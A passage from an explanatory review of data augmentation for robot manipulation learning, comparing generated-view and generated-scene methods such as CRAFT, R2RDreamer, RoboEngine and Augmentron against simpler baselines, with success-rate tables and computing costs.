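| Object colour | 3 | 10 | 35 | 53 |

CRAFT beat VISTA by 55 to 28, but its policies trained on 1,000 generated demonstrations plus the real ones, while the comparison policies had at most 200 demonstrations. Quantity made a large difference in another of the team's experiments, which used simulation to transfer tasks from one robot to another. Success rose from between 6% and 22% with equal numbers of generated and real demonstrations to between 83% and 89% with 1,000 generated demonstrations that were also more varied. The table therefore doesn't show how much better CRAFT's views are than VISTA's for the same amount of data.

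VISTA's results also depend on who runs it. Its developers report better robustness to new viewpoints, and in CRAFT's tests a fine-tuned version raised successes from 11 to 28. But *InfiNoVA* (2026) reports 7.5% success from random camera positions both with VISTA and without augmentation, compared with 40.5% for its own method. These experiments used different robots, tasks and camera positions. The teams also ran their competitors' methods, and a team can usually tune its own system better than someone else's.

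ReShoot suggests that training can make a policy somewhat more robust to camera changes without showing it new views. In the simulated tests with a moved camera, the success rate rose by 22.5 points, although the generated videos kept the original viewpoint. Kim and colleagues think that varied colours and textures made the policy rely more on the structure of the scene.

### Moving the objects and the actions together

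A system that shows the cup in a new place also has to change the robot's actions. CRAFT does this in its simulator, which adapts the arm's path to the new position and keeps only the attempts that succeed.

R2RDreamer edits the recording directly. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *R2RDreamer*, use a depth camera to turn each object into a cloud of 3D points P. They then apply one transformation T to both these points and the gripper's recorded positions A during the grasp:

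new points = T · P  new gripper positions = T · A

If T moves the cup 5 cm to the right, the grasp shifts 5 cm to the right too. A planner or simple interpolation supplies the movement before and after the grasp. The system then projects the points back into the camera image, leaving black gaps where surfaces are missing or uncertain. A video model fills these gaps.

The next table shows the average success rate, in percent, on four tasks with objects in new positions. Diffusion Policy is a small network trained for one task, while π0 is a large pretrained policy that also takes instructions.

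| Training demonstrations | Diffusion Policy | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 real | 3 | 3 |
| 1 real, plus R2RDreamer | 28 | 30 |
| 5 real | 8 | 9 |
| 15 real | 23 | 30 |
| 30 real | 43 | 52 |

One real demonstration with its generated variations therefore worked about as well as 15 real ones, and clearly worse than 30. The percentages are consistent with 32 trials per task, so small differences in the table mean little. R2RDreamer also needed more real data than the table shows, because the researchers fine-tuned its video model on recordings from their own robot.

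### Random textures and real rooms

Simple image edits often provide much of the benefit of a generator. In RoboAug's table, replacing backgrounds with random textures raised average success across the three robots from about 15% to 25%, while RoboEngine's generated backgrounds raised it to 32%. In GenAug's largest simulated comparison, one policy succeeded in 79.1% of trials in new surroundings after training with random photos as backgrounds and in 77.6% after training with GenAug, when neither used depth. When the robot had to put things on an unfamiliar object, success was much lower with random photos, at 35.5% compared with 83.6% for GenAug.

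*Green Screen Augmentation Enables Scene Generalisation in Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes recording demonstrations in front of a green screen so that the background is easy to replace. In one test in a new scene, the success rate was 64% without augmentation, 84% with random textures, and 72% with generated backgrounds. In a second test, the rates were 48%, 88%, and 88%, respectively.

Tandon and colleagues tried an even cruder baseline, replacing everything in the picture except the robot and task objects with static, large pixels, blur, solid black or altered colours. The table shows success rates in percent, with 150 trials per score.

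| Added to the real demonstrations | Original set-up | New objects | Steel surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and other crude edits | 68.7 | 52.0 | 48.0 |
| RoboEngine | 57.3 | 53.3 | 41.3 |
| Augmentron | 71.3 | 66.0 | 60.7 |

Adding noise worked about as well as RoboEngine with new objects and better in the other two conditions. Augmentron did best, but it added two edited copies of each demonstration, while the other methods added one. A second copy with different noise might have brought the noise method's results closer to Augmentron's.

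Crude edits also take far less computing. On a machine with eight H100 GPUs, Augmentron took 0.47 hours to edit half an hour of footage from four cameras, while RoboEngine took 8.14 hours. At those speeds, editing all 9.16 hours of demonstrations once would take less than nine hours with Augmentron and about six days with RoboEngine. RoboAug uses about 0.2 GPU-hours to generate a 200-frame demonstration, or about 50 GPU-hours for the 250 it generates per task.

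The strongest alternative to generated scenes may be a few people recording real demonstrations with portable equipment. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) found that success in new places grows roughly as a power of the number of rooms and objects in the training data, while extra demonstrations in the same room soon stop helping. After four people collected data for one afternoon, policies trained on it for two tasks succeeded about 90% of the time in new rooms with new objects. This supports the idea behind generated scenes, which add variety, but it also means that a small team can quickly collect varied real data for a simple task.

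The experiments with RoboAug, Augmentron, ReShoot and CRAFT didn't include policies trained on demonstrations from additional real rooms. R2RDreamer's comparison with 5, 15 and 30 real demonstrations comes closest, but it measures how useful generated data are for new object positions, not new rooms.
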